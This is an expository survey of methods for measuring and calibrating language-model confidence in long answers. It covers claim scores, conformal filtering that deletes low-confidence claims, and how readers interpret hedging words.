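Abbasli and colleagues ask whether claim scores can help someone decide to accept, reject or check a statement. Their score combines the share of sampled answers that contain a claim with either the model's stated confidence or the claim's token probabilities. They then correct the score using labelled examples.

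Abbasli and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.006 on TriviaQA and 0.412 on TruthfulQA. This can happen when a question has a false premise, such as "Which bacterium causes stiff person syndrome?" A model that accepts the premise may make several fluent, confident claims about a bacterium unrelated to the disease, and splitting the answer into claims doesn't test the premise. A method in which one model cross-examines another's answer for contradictions did better, with an ECE of 0.112. The researchers conclude that confidence alone is not enough for such questions and that the system needs an outside check.

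The two GPT-4o figures are not quite a clean comparison because they differ in the confidence signal as well as the questions. The trivia scores relied entirely on agreement between samples, and the TruthfulQA scores relied entirely on stated confidence.

The 0.006 is also less impressive than it looks, because the method's AUROC on the same trivia questions was 0.62, compared with 0.77 for a simple score based on the probability of the answer's wording. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the simple score also had the lower ECE, although the paper's text reports an improvement for every model. Trivia answers are short, which leaves little to split into claims. The study provides stronger evidence that claim scores fail on false premises than that they help elsewhere.

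### Errors in the labels

A claim-level test needs many labels, and automatic graders make mistakes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence score for each claim. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used Wikipedia articles to label the 100 claims, without seeing the scores. It marked 20 as contradicted, but Meyer and colleagues checked those 20 by hand and overturned 15.

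After correction, 83 claims were labeled supported, five contradicted and 12 undecidable. Average confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, so even the false claims scored fairly high. Still, the AUROC was fairly high at 0.88. With only five false claims, neither their average confidence nor the AUROC is precise.

As with the undecided answers earlier, whether the model is well calibrated depends on how the 12 undecidable claims count. It is slightly underconfident if they are excluded and probably overconfident if they count as wrong. The hand check also skipped the claims that the grader had marked as supported. Some of those may be false, which would make the model's measured accuracy too high.

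Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, work out how random label errors affect AUROC. If a share e of the labels is wrong and true and false items are equally common, AUROC falls by e × (2A − 1), where A is its real value. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect scorer would have a measured AUROC of 0.90, and one with a real AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.74. The same share of errors therefore lowers AUROC more for better scorers. Errors that favour one method can be more harmful, because they may change which method looks best.

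Their benchmark, SALT, removes this source of error by using tasks with long answers that a program can compute exactly. Models multiply matrices, predict the output of Python code, write the complement of a DNA sequence or list every animal in a passage. The smallest unit is a single item, such as one number in a matrix, and a larger unit is a line, such as a row. A program compares each unit with the right answer, so no grader has to interpret anything.

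Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models on six such tasks. Confidence distinguished right from wrong much better for lines than for items. Within a single answer, the AUROC for items was between 0.45 and 0.70 for many models, often little better than guessing.

This result reveals a weakness in pooling claims from many answers. Suppose a model writes two answers of ten claims each:

- An easy answer has nine true claims, and every claim has confidence 0.9.
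- A hard answer has three true claims, and every claim has confidence 0.3.

The pooled scores are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and the pooled AUROC is 0.81. But within each answer the AUROC is 0.5, because all ten claims have the same score. A reader can use the scores to decide which answer to distrust, but not which claim within it. A tester who wants to use scores to locate errors should therefore also calculate AUROC within each answer.

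SALT also shows that errors in one answer are connected. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues altered parts of the model's own DNA answers and had it continue. The model made more mistakes after wrong letters, even though the correct letter at each position depends only on the input. A thousand claims from 50 answers therefore provide less independent evidence than a thousand claims from a thousand answers. Margins of error should come from resampling whole answers, not single claims.

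Even exact labels depend on which proposition is being scored. SALT marks an item as correct only if it is in the right position. If a model leaves out the first animal in a list, all the others move up one place and count as wrong. Amit and colleagues tried an alternative that lines up matching items, and accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict rule because a right number in the wrong row of a matrix is often as harmful as a wrong number. That rule makes sense for matrices but not for biographies, where a sentence's position doesn't affect whether it is true. Results on tables of numbers may also not carry over to prose for other reasons.

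### The split changes the score

The paragraph on stiff person syndrome has no single correct division into claims, and the percentage that are true depends on how it is divided. If each sentence counts as one claim, four of six are true, or 67%, setting aside the undecided part of the opening sentence. The division used in the table gives 78%. Merging the table's three claims about treatments that help lowers the figure to 75%, and merging the two dopamine claims as well raises it to 80%.

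A sentence with many true details counts for more when a tester splits it into finer claims, and so does an error that spreads over several claims. The split also changes which proposition each confidence score is about.

This especially affects comparisons between systems. Liu and Wang let CURE list its own claims but used a separate program to extract claims from the baseline models' answers, so some of CURE's advantage could come from how it divides its statements. The rise from 78% to 84% on FactBench between two stages of CURE's training is more reliable evidence, because the model lists its own claims at both stages.

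The usual remedy is to set the splitting instructions before the test, apply the same splitter to every system and report how many claims each answer produced. Repeating the analysis with a coarser split shows whether a conclusion depends on the split. None of these steps shows that the split is correct. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that GPT-4o was 95% consistent across ten runs, with a 6.4% rate of splitting or labelling errors, but the researchers checked only 30 samples, which they had picked themselves.

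### Easy claims raise the average

Suppose a model makes ten specific claims about a scientist's career, gives each a confidence of 0.9 and gets half of them right. The ECE is 0.40 and the AUROC is 0.5. If it adds 30 obvious claims, all true and all at 0.99, the ECE falls to 0.11 and the AUROC rises to 0.93, even though the model is no better at judging the claims that a reader might want to check.

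The same 2024 study found a similar pattern in real answers, where sampling methods gave the lowest confidence in the middle. The researchers suggest that openings and endings contain general statements, such as that a person is famous, which recur across samples, while the specific facts in the middle vary more.

A tester can detect the problem by reporting results separately for general and specific claims. A large gap between the two means the overall average is misleading. Someone must still decide which claims count as general, and the answer may depend on the reader, since a fact that is obvious to a specialist may be new to a patient.

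CURE subtracts 0.6 points for each claim, which discourages false claims but does little to prevent padding. An obvious claim with a 99% chance of being true adds 0.39 points on average, while a more useful claim with a 70% chance adds only 0.10. The system penalises irrelevant claims, but a relevant claim can still give the reader no new information.

### What the claims leave out

An answer can mislead even if each of its claims is true. A biography that merges two people with the same name may contain only facts that are true of one or the other. Chiang and Lee designed D-FActScore to measure text with such ambiguous names. Splitting an answer into claims can also remove the links between them. "She left the company, and its profits doubled" becomes two true claims, and the split loses the suggestion that her departure helped.

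This failure shows up when every claim passes but a grader who reads the whole answer objects to it. One repair is to show the surrounding text to the grader who scores each claim. Another is to turn the link into a claim of its own, such as "her departure caused the rise in profits". But when the writer only implies the link, the splitter has to predict what a reader would infer.

Scoring single claims doesn't measure omissions. The paragraph on stiff person syndrome doesn't mention that a small minority of cases are linked to cancer, which a doctor would want to know, but this omission doesn't make any of its 19 claims less true. Cutting the paragraph down to its last sentence would leave out much more, yet every remaining claim would be true. Deleting low-confidence claims also removes information without lowering the scores of the claims that remain, whether a developer uses a simple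 threshold, as Liu and Wang do, or a method that guarantees a limit on errors.

To detect omissions, a tester has to check an answer against a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Liu and Wang did this on a benchmark with such lists and found that CURE covered about as many facts as the original model. Coverage fell when they raised the charge from 0.6 to 1.0, as expected, because a true claim then earns nothing. Such lists take work to write and reflect their writers' views of what matters. They also measure coverage without giving a confidence score for it. Confidence that an answer leaves out nothing important has to be scored for the whole answer, not for any single claim in it.

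Opinions and advice often don't split into checkable claims. "Patients should try benzodiazepines first" depends on facts about benefits and side effects, but also on a judgement about how to weigh them. CURE's training penalises claims that a grader can't verify, so it may teach the model to leave such advice out. Meyer and colleagues say their study doesn't cover subjective advice.

A tester can rewrite the advice as "a current guideline recommends benzodiazepines first", which is easy to check, but a doctor can accept that statement and still think the drug is wrong for a particular patient. It seems better to leave the advice unscored, label it as unscored and report how much of the answer has no score. Otherwise a reader may take several scores of 0.9 on the surrounding facts as support for the advice.

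## Scoring the answer as a whole

A doctor deciding whether to use the pneumonia answer as it stands needs one number for the whole text. Combining the claim scores can produce this answer-level confidence, but each rule for combining them gives the probability of a different proposition.

The table shows the results of applying four rules to two answers, each with ten claims. In the first answer, every claim has a confidence of 0.90, as before. In the second, nine claims have a confidence of 0.95 and one has 0.45.

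| Rule | Ten at 0.90 | Nine at 0.95, one at 0.45 | Matching proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.35 | 0.28 | Every claim is true, if errors are independent |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.45 | The weakest claim is true |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | A claim picked at random from the answer is true |
| Chance of passing a threshold | 0.93 | 0.96 | At least eight claims are true, if errors are independent |

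The mean is the same for both answers, although the second contains a claim that is more likely false than true. The threshold rule ranks the second answer higher. The minimum reflects the weak claim, but it is only an upper bound on the chance that the whole answer is right, because the whole can't be more likely to be right than its weakest claim.

The product is the most sensitive to errors in the claims' scores. If ten claims scored at 0.90 each really have an 85% chance of being true, the mean is too high by 0.05, but the product is 0.35 when it should be 0.20.

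### When claims stand or fall together

Errors in one answer are often connected, as the SALT tests showed. If the model has confused one pneumonia trial with another, its claims about that trial's size, dose and result may all be wrong. In the next table, every claim stays at 0.90 and only the grouping of errors changes.

| How the ten claims stand or fall | All ten true | At least eight true | Expected share true |
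|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| In five pairs | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| In two groups of five | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| All together | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If ten claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true depends on how their errors are related. It is about 0.35 if the claims are independent and 0.90 if they are always all true or all false together. It is zero if every answer contains exactly one false claim, equally likely to be any of the ten, even though each claim is still true 90% of the time.

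A developer with enough labelled answers can count how often the whole answer was right, without assuming anything about dependence between claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports both claim-level and whole-answer figures for two models that searched Wikipedia before answering trivia questions. The evidence supported 88% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 86% of those by the much older Llama 3.1 8B, but it fully supported 85% of GPT-6 Luna's answers and only 67% of Llama's. Llama may have made more claims per answer, or its errors may have been spread over more answers. The comparison is rough because each model labelled its own claims, but the claim-level figures alone would make the two systems look about equally reliable.

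### A probability for every grade

One number can't describe both ends of that table. If the ten claims are independent, the answer has a 35% chance of no errors, 39% of one, 19% of two and 7% of more. If the claims are either all true or all false, it has a 90% chance of no errors and a 10% chance of getting every claim wrong. The expected share of true claims is the same in both cases, but the doctor might reasonably treat the two answers very differently.

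A single score for a long answer has the same ambiguity as LoVeC's sentence scores, because it can mean the chance that everything is right or the share that is right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* and proposed reporting a distribution instead, with a probability for each grade, typically from 0 to 5. They treat the label as a distribution too, since graders may give the same answer different grades.

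To get these probabilities, they had the model grade its own answer repeatedly and counted how often it gave each grade. As a second method, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many were very similar to the original, fairly similar and so on. To test the probabilities, they treated each grade as a yes-or-no claim, such as "this answer deserves a 4", calculated the ECE for each claim, and averaged the results, weighted by how often each grade occurred. Because that average treats mistaking a 4 for a 5 the same as mistaking it for a 0, they also measured the correlation between expected and actual grades.

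Neither method was better on every task. Across five models, all now obsolete, similarity between answers had the lower average calibration error on ambiguous factual questions (0.18, against 0.29 for self-grading). On news summaries, self-grading had a much lower error (0.15 against 0.65), perhaps because two good summaries of an article can differ a lot.

The distribution is the most informative format discussed so far, because it gives both the mean and the chance of passing any threshold. But it is harder to test, because each grade needs enough examples of its own. Repeated self-grading, like agreement, measures consistency rather than correctness.

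### Four methods on long scientific answers

Many methods score the whole response rather than its individual claims. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them on science and mathematics questions, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

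Three of the four methods failed:

- Claim-Conditioned Probability estimates a confidence for each token, based on whether its likely alternatives would contradict it, and multiplies the results. The product vanishes in long text. A thousand tokens at 0.99 each give 0.00004, whether or not the answer is right.
- Stated confidence again clustered at a few high values and had no visible relation to correctness in ordinary chat models. OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on hard questions.
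- P(True) was close to 1 for many models, right or wrong. Müller and colleagues trace this to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which in most of the model families they tested pushed token probabilities towards 0 and 1.

Recalibration can't fix scores that have all collapsed to the same value, because identical scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Only agreement, the share of ten sampled responses that reached the same conclusion, matched accuracy well across models and subjects. Ding, by contrast, found that gpt-4.1 was often consistently wrong on graduate-level science. The format may explain part of the difference, because Müller and colleagues had the model judge each multiple-choice option separately as correct or incorrect. Most options are wrong, so many of these judgments may be easy rejections that the samples agree on and get right.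 The researchers accept that a model can repeat an error, but they saw no sign that this was a systematic problem on their tasks.

One of their summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also lenient, because it would be perfect even if every score were 0.2 too high. The calibration plots are better evidence.

Confidence in this benchmark is confidence that the final conclusion is correct, although the responses run to thousands of tokens. A response that reaches the right number through a faulty step counts as correct. Like Amit and colleagues, the researchers chose questions that can be graded by their final answer to avoid grading errors. The result therefore supports using agreement to score a long answer's conclusion, but does not show how well agreement works for the rest of the text.

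### The preface paradox

A low score for a whole answer can seem to contradict high scores for its parts. Philosophers call a version of this problem the preface paradox, which David Makinson introduced in 1965. An author has carefully checked every statement in a book and so believes each one. But the author also knows that even carefully checked books usually contain mistakes, and says in the preface that this one surely does too. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they can't all be true.

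The beliefs don't conflict when stated as probabilities. If a book makes 1,000 independent statements and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that the book has no errors is 37%. The author can be nearly certain of any one statement and still expect a mistake somewhere.

The difficulty arises for plain belief, which is yes or no. Many philosophers hold that someone who believes two things should also believe that both are true. Applying this principle a thousand times commits the author to believing that the book has no errors, which contradicts the preface.

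Henry Kyburg gave up the principle. If belief only requires a high enough probability, each statement can meet that standard while the combination falls short. But people constantly reason from several beliefs at once, and Kyburg's view leaves it unclear when they may. Another option is to keep the principle and say that the author thinks each statement very likely but doesn't fully believe it. By that standard, few people could claim to believe much, since nearly every belief carries some risk of error. Logicians who work on paraconsistent logic accept that some beliefs contradict each other and reject the usual rule that a contradiction implies every statement. Their approach doesn't help a reader decide how far to rely on the book.

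This matters when a system uses confidence scores to decide what to show, but it doesn't affect the scores themselves, which are already probabilities. A program that displays every claim scoring above 0.9 makes a yes-or-no decision about each one, and the reader sees a paragraph with no sign of doubt. Kyburg's reply fits this case best, because the reader has good grounds to rely on any one sentence but not on all of them together. To protect someone who relies on the whole paragraph, the developer has to choose the cutoff by considering all the claims together.

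### Conformal factuality, step by step

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to choose such a cutoff. It deletes low-scoring claims until, with a probability the developer picks, every remaining claim is supported. The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses past errors to set limits on future ones. It works as follows:

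1. Collect questions like those the system will face, have the model answer them, and split the answers into claims.
2. Score every claim and have a grader label it.
3. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim. If there are none, record "none", which ranks below every score.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate α. With n answers, calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest recorded value as the cutoff.
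5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the cutoff, and join the rest into a text.

Here is an invented calibration set of nine answers, sorted by the recorded value.

| Answer | Scores of true claims | Scores of false claims | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | | none |
| B | 0.85, 0.50 | | none |
| C | 0.90, 0.75, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 |
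| E | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| F | 0.85, 0.60, 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| G | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.40 | 0.55 |
| H | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| I | 0.80, 0.45 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.90 |

For an 80% target, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth smallest value, 0.70. If a new answer has six claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.30, the system keeps the first four. For a 90% target, the cutoff is the ninth value, 0.90, and the system keeps only the first two. For a 95% target, k rounds up to 10, but there is no tenth value, so the system has to delete every claim. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration answers.

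The proof assumes that the new answer comes from the same source as the other nine. Its highest false score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. There is an 80% chance that it falls in the lowest eight, and in that case the cutoff removes all the answer's false claims.

Random scores would give the same guarantee, but the system would have to delete far more claims. Even in the example, the 0.70 cutoff keeps only 11 of the 21 true claims, along with one of the 10 false ones.

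Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 and hand-labelled its answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how often it appeared in five further answers. On biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from about 25% to 80%, but the method removed about half the claims. On mathematics problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed only about a tenth of the claims.

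Deletion can also remove useful context. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed several people with that name and added that it needed more information. The filtered answer was a short biography of Sleepy John Estes, the blues musician, with no indication that other people shared the name.

### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over many questions and many possible calibration sets. A particular calibration set may give a cutoff that is somewhat too strict or too loose. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into halves, one for calibration and one for testing, the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of that variation comes from the small test sets.

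The average can also hide weak areas. If a system succeeds on 95% of questions about famous people and 70% of those about obscure ones, and four in five questions are about famous people, its overall rate is 90%. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this pattern in 8,516 biographies, where the original method's failure rate varied with how many views the subject's Wikipedia page received. No method can guarantee the rate for every question without strong assumptions about the data, so Cherian and colleagues guarantee it within groups that the developer names in advance. Their version keeps more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones than the original.

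The guarantee also assumes the labels are correct. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as acceptable, so an opinion can pass the filter even if nobody has agreed with it. In a medical test by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo checked whether each claim was supported by a reference answer, and most of the reference answers had been written by another language model.

An answer with no claims counts as a success because it contains no false ones. A developer could therefore meet any target by deleting every claim. The proof depends on this convention because sometimes an empty answer is the only safe output.

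One response is to relax the target proposition so that some claims can be false. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a version that requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be true, though they found that it gained little. For the biographies, Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims.

They also reversed the procedure. The system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the resulting probability, instead of fixing the probability and deleting as many claims as necessary. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, but almost all of it remained at 63%. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated. This design seems more useful for a reader because it scores the answer as a whole and states what the score means, which is the probability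 that the reference supports every claim in the text.

### Filtering a chain of reasoning

The original filter treats claims as separate facts, which doesn't work for an argument. In one algebra problem, it deleted the step that gave a second formula for a line's slope but kept the next step, which began "Setting these equal". *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires each step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it.

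Their system has GPT-4o draw a graph of which steps rely on which. For each possible cutoff, it removes the low-scoring steps and then any step that relies on a removed one. The rest of the procedure is as before, except that the value recorded for each calibration answer marks the point where the remaining steps stop forming a sound argument.

On competition mathematics problems, the method reached 90% on this stricter standard while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The remaining steps were also more useful to the model. When it was asked to fill the gaps in its own filtered solutions, at a 95% target, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%, compared with 26% using the original filter.

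An argument can be sound but incomplete. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter. GPT-4o also did poorly at producing graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies made no sense, since one fact about a person's life seldom follows from another. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step "follows" depends on the reader, because a mathematician needs fewer steps than a schoolchild.

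### How much text survives

Many current systems search for documents before answering, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. Two tests from autumn 2026 applied conformal filtering to such systems. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, September 2026) tested systems that search up to three times, using earlier results to write later queries. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of filtered responses counted as fully supported, compared with 56% to 76% without filtering. But filtering kept only 4% to 31% of the claims.

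The worst case was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small OpenAI model, on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The filter left 90% of its responses empty, and all of these counted as successes. On average, only 72% of the responses with any text left were fully supported. A user who read "95% reliable" and then received an answer that wasn't empty would have been badly misled.

The October test, in which the model itself decides whether to keep searching, included the much newer GPT-6 Luna. Its results on Natural Questions show the downside of each increase in the target.

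| Target | Responses with any text left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among responses with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

The filter did better on trivia questions, leaving some text in 51% of GPT-6 Luna's responses at the 95% target. Across both models and all three datasets in October, it kept between 11% and 43% of claims at that target.

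A careful developer would probably see smaller losses than these. Rehman and Yeh used 30 calibration answers at a time, and with so few, a 95% target sets the cutoff at the highest score of any unsupported claim. A single unsupported claim that scores too high can then raise the cutoff enough to remove most of the text from every later answer. Their scores also measure how similar a claim is to the retrieved passages, so a claim with the wrong date can score almost as high as one with the right date.

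*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared large language models with small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. The small models scored claims as well as the large ones or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But at high targets, every scorer tested kept few true claims.

They also tested answers that differed from the calibration set. When the cutoff was based on GPT-4's claims, the success rate for answers by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones lowered the success rate sharply. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set restored it, but left many more answers empty. A developer who changes the model, the prompt or the kind of question should therefore calibrate again.

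Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many answers still have text after filtering and how often that text is enough to answer the question. Their most informative measure counts how many answers still contain enough correct information after filtering, among only those that did before. This separates information lost to the filter from gaps that were already there.

If a short answer makes only one claim, a method that deletes uncertain claims can only keep the answer or withhold it. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) raises this problem and proposes making claims less specific instead. A model that is unsure of Marie Curie's birth year could then write that she was born in the 1860s.

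## Expressing confidence in words and testing it on readers

A model can express its confidence in an uncertain claim, as in "I'm about 60% sure that the trial used prednisone", instead of deleting the claim or making it vaguer. A tester could treat each such statement as a claim-level score. Alternatively, the tester could evaluate the whole text at once by giving it to readers, asking them related questions and checking whether their predictions are calibrated.

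### Calibration in the reader's forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a model's calibration by the forecasts readers make after reading its text. In the paper's example, a doctor asks a model for a clinical note and later has to decide which condition the patient has. After reading the note, the doctor might give 60% to condition A, 30% to B and 10% to C. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated over many texts and questions.

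The definition comes in several strengths. The strictest covers the whole forecast, so that among all the cases with a 60/30/10 forecast, the first answer is right 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. A weaker version, which Band and colleagues use in their tests, looks only at the reader's top answer:

Pr(top answer is right | reader gives it probability β) = β, for every β from 0 to 1.

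Each label belongs to a question with a known answer, so nobody has to decide whether the clinical note as a whole is "correct", and an entire biography is no longer marked wrong because of one false detail. Omissions also count if someone asks about them. If the Marie Curie biography left out her second Nobel Prize, a reader would confidently give the wrong number of prizes.

Band and colleagues also defend the target on the grounds that it helps readers make decisions. A reader with calibrated forecasts can work out the expected loss from each possible choice, even when the model doesn't know the answer.

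### Training on a simulated reader

To train a model for this target, Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model from Meta, and a set of trivia questions. In the first four of six steps, the model learned to write paragraphs with confidence statements, and the last two steps adjusted those statements.

1. A language model turns each trivia question into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about" its topic.
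2. The base model writes many paragraphs for each request.
3. Another model, Anthropic's Claude 2, merges them into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflect how often each claim appeared.
4. The base model trains on these pairs of requests and merged paragraphs.
5. The trained model writes a new paragraph, which goes to a simulated reader together with the original trivia question. One small model lists the answers that the paragraph suggests, and another gives each a probability.
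6. Reinforcement learning then rewards the writer with the logarithm of the probability that the simulated reader gave to the right answer.

The logarithmic score penalises both bluffing and excessive caution. Suppose there are two possible answers and the writer's favourite is right 60% of the time. A paragraph that leads the reader to say 60% scores −0.67 on average, compared with −0.98 for one that leads the reader to say 90% and −0.69 for one that leaves the reader at 50%.

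The main comparison was with the same base model trained on the same questions only to give correct answers. On new trivia questions, readers of the linguistically calibrated model, whether simulated or human, had much lower calibration error and were at least as accurate. The result also held for science and biomedical questions, though only with simulated readers. Readers' forecasts covered a wide range, so the model had not just led them to repeat its average accuracy every time.

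The human readers were told to ignore anything they already knew, so the results apply to people who rely entirely on the text. Many of the confidence statements were percentages, which are hard to misread. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how readers interpret words such as "probably".

A statement of uncertainty can mislead. The model's biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa. A reader who believed the hedge would have split their forecast between two wrong answers.

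### One paragraph, different questions

The definition doesn't specify which questions to ask, and that choice can change how a text is judged. In an invented paragraph about a trial of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the model writes that it is "about 80% sure" of each of ten details. Five are about the trial's background (year, country, journal, number of hospitals and number of patients), and five are about treatment (dose, length of the course, route, eligible patients and main side effect). All the background details are right, but two of the treatment details are wrong. A reader who accepts the 80% gets these results.

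| Follow-up questions | Reader's confidence | Answers right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten details | 0.80 | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
| The five background details | 0.80 | 5 of 5 | 0.04 |
| The five treatment details | 0.80 | 3 of 5 | 0.28 |

Ten answers are too few for a real test, but the same proportions over hundreds of paragraphs would give the same scores. The text is calibrated for a student quizzed on everything in it, but for a doctor who asks only about treatment, it is overconfident by 20 points and scores worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Band and colleagues acknowledge that their quiz questions are only a proxy for the questions people face in real decisions, and suggest collecting a more representative set.

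Calibration depends on the reader as much as on the questions. If the paragraph had said "likely" instead of "about 80% sure", two readers could take the word to mean different probabilities without misunderstanding it. A reader who takes it to mean 80% would get the results in the table. One who takes it to mean 60% would be calibrated on the treatment questions and underconfident by 20 points on the full set.

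### What hedging words mean to people and models

People take the same word to mean very different probabilities. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have found that "possible" can refer to anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take a word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions of probability, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers for the rest, with the largest gap at "possible" (about 51, against 37 for people). People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely"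 add up to 85, while the models' add up to 96. A patient who reads in a model's answer that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore infer a lower risk than the model would give if asked for a number.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 ended up 4.5 points from the starting number on average. Llama 3 8B was off by 28 points, worse than the 25 expected from always answering 50.

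A model can define "likely" as people do and still use it for answers that are usually wrong. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by collecting human values for 115 expressions, averaging 336 ratings each. They then prompted GPT-4o to hedge its answers and fitted a value to each expression so that the values best predicted which answers were right. Some of the results on science exam questions follow.

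| Expression | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Surprisingly, "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than "very likely". The fitted values are less trustworthy than their order. Every value that Duan and colleagues print for GPT-4o is a multiple of 1/31, with the lowest at exactly 0 and the highest at exactly 1, which suggests that they stretched a much narrower range to fill the scale. The 36% for "very likely" therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o is right 36% of the time when it uses that phrase.

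*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that models don't even rank their hedging words consistently from one dataset to another. A developer who fits such a dictionary on science questions should check it again before using it on medical ones.

Most real hedges are also longer than a word or two. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, paid people to rate the confidence expressed in 10,000 model-written sentences, with five ratings per sentence. They trained a small program to predict the average rating, and its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. But before averaging, they discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the mean for that level of confidence, which left only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. The 7-point error is therefore measured against averages that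 exclude most of the disagreement between raters.

Tao and colleagues used the program to test how well models hedge. On a set of hard factual questions, the confidence expressed in the wording of GPT-5 mini's answers had an ECE of 0.48. Telling the model to hedge when unsure lowered the ECE to 0.34 and raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81. Asking for a numerical confidence score instead gave the same AUROC and a lower ECE, 0.29. On two easier sets, numerical scores separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than hedges did, but had a worse ECE.

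In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent readers' interpretations of each hedged statement as a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 that shows how much they vary, instead of a single average. Two phrases can both average 0.7 but differ in spread. With parameters of 70 and 30, nearly all readings fall between 0.6 and 0.8, while with 7 and 3 they range from about 0.4 to 0.9. The system corrects the average using labelled answers, finds phrases with a similar distribution and has a model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58%. However, the readers were language models, so the curves may not show how much people disagree.

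The same person can respond differently to a hedge depending on its language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages paired with English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

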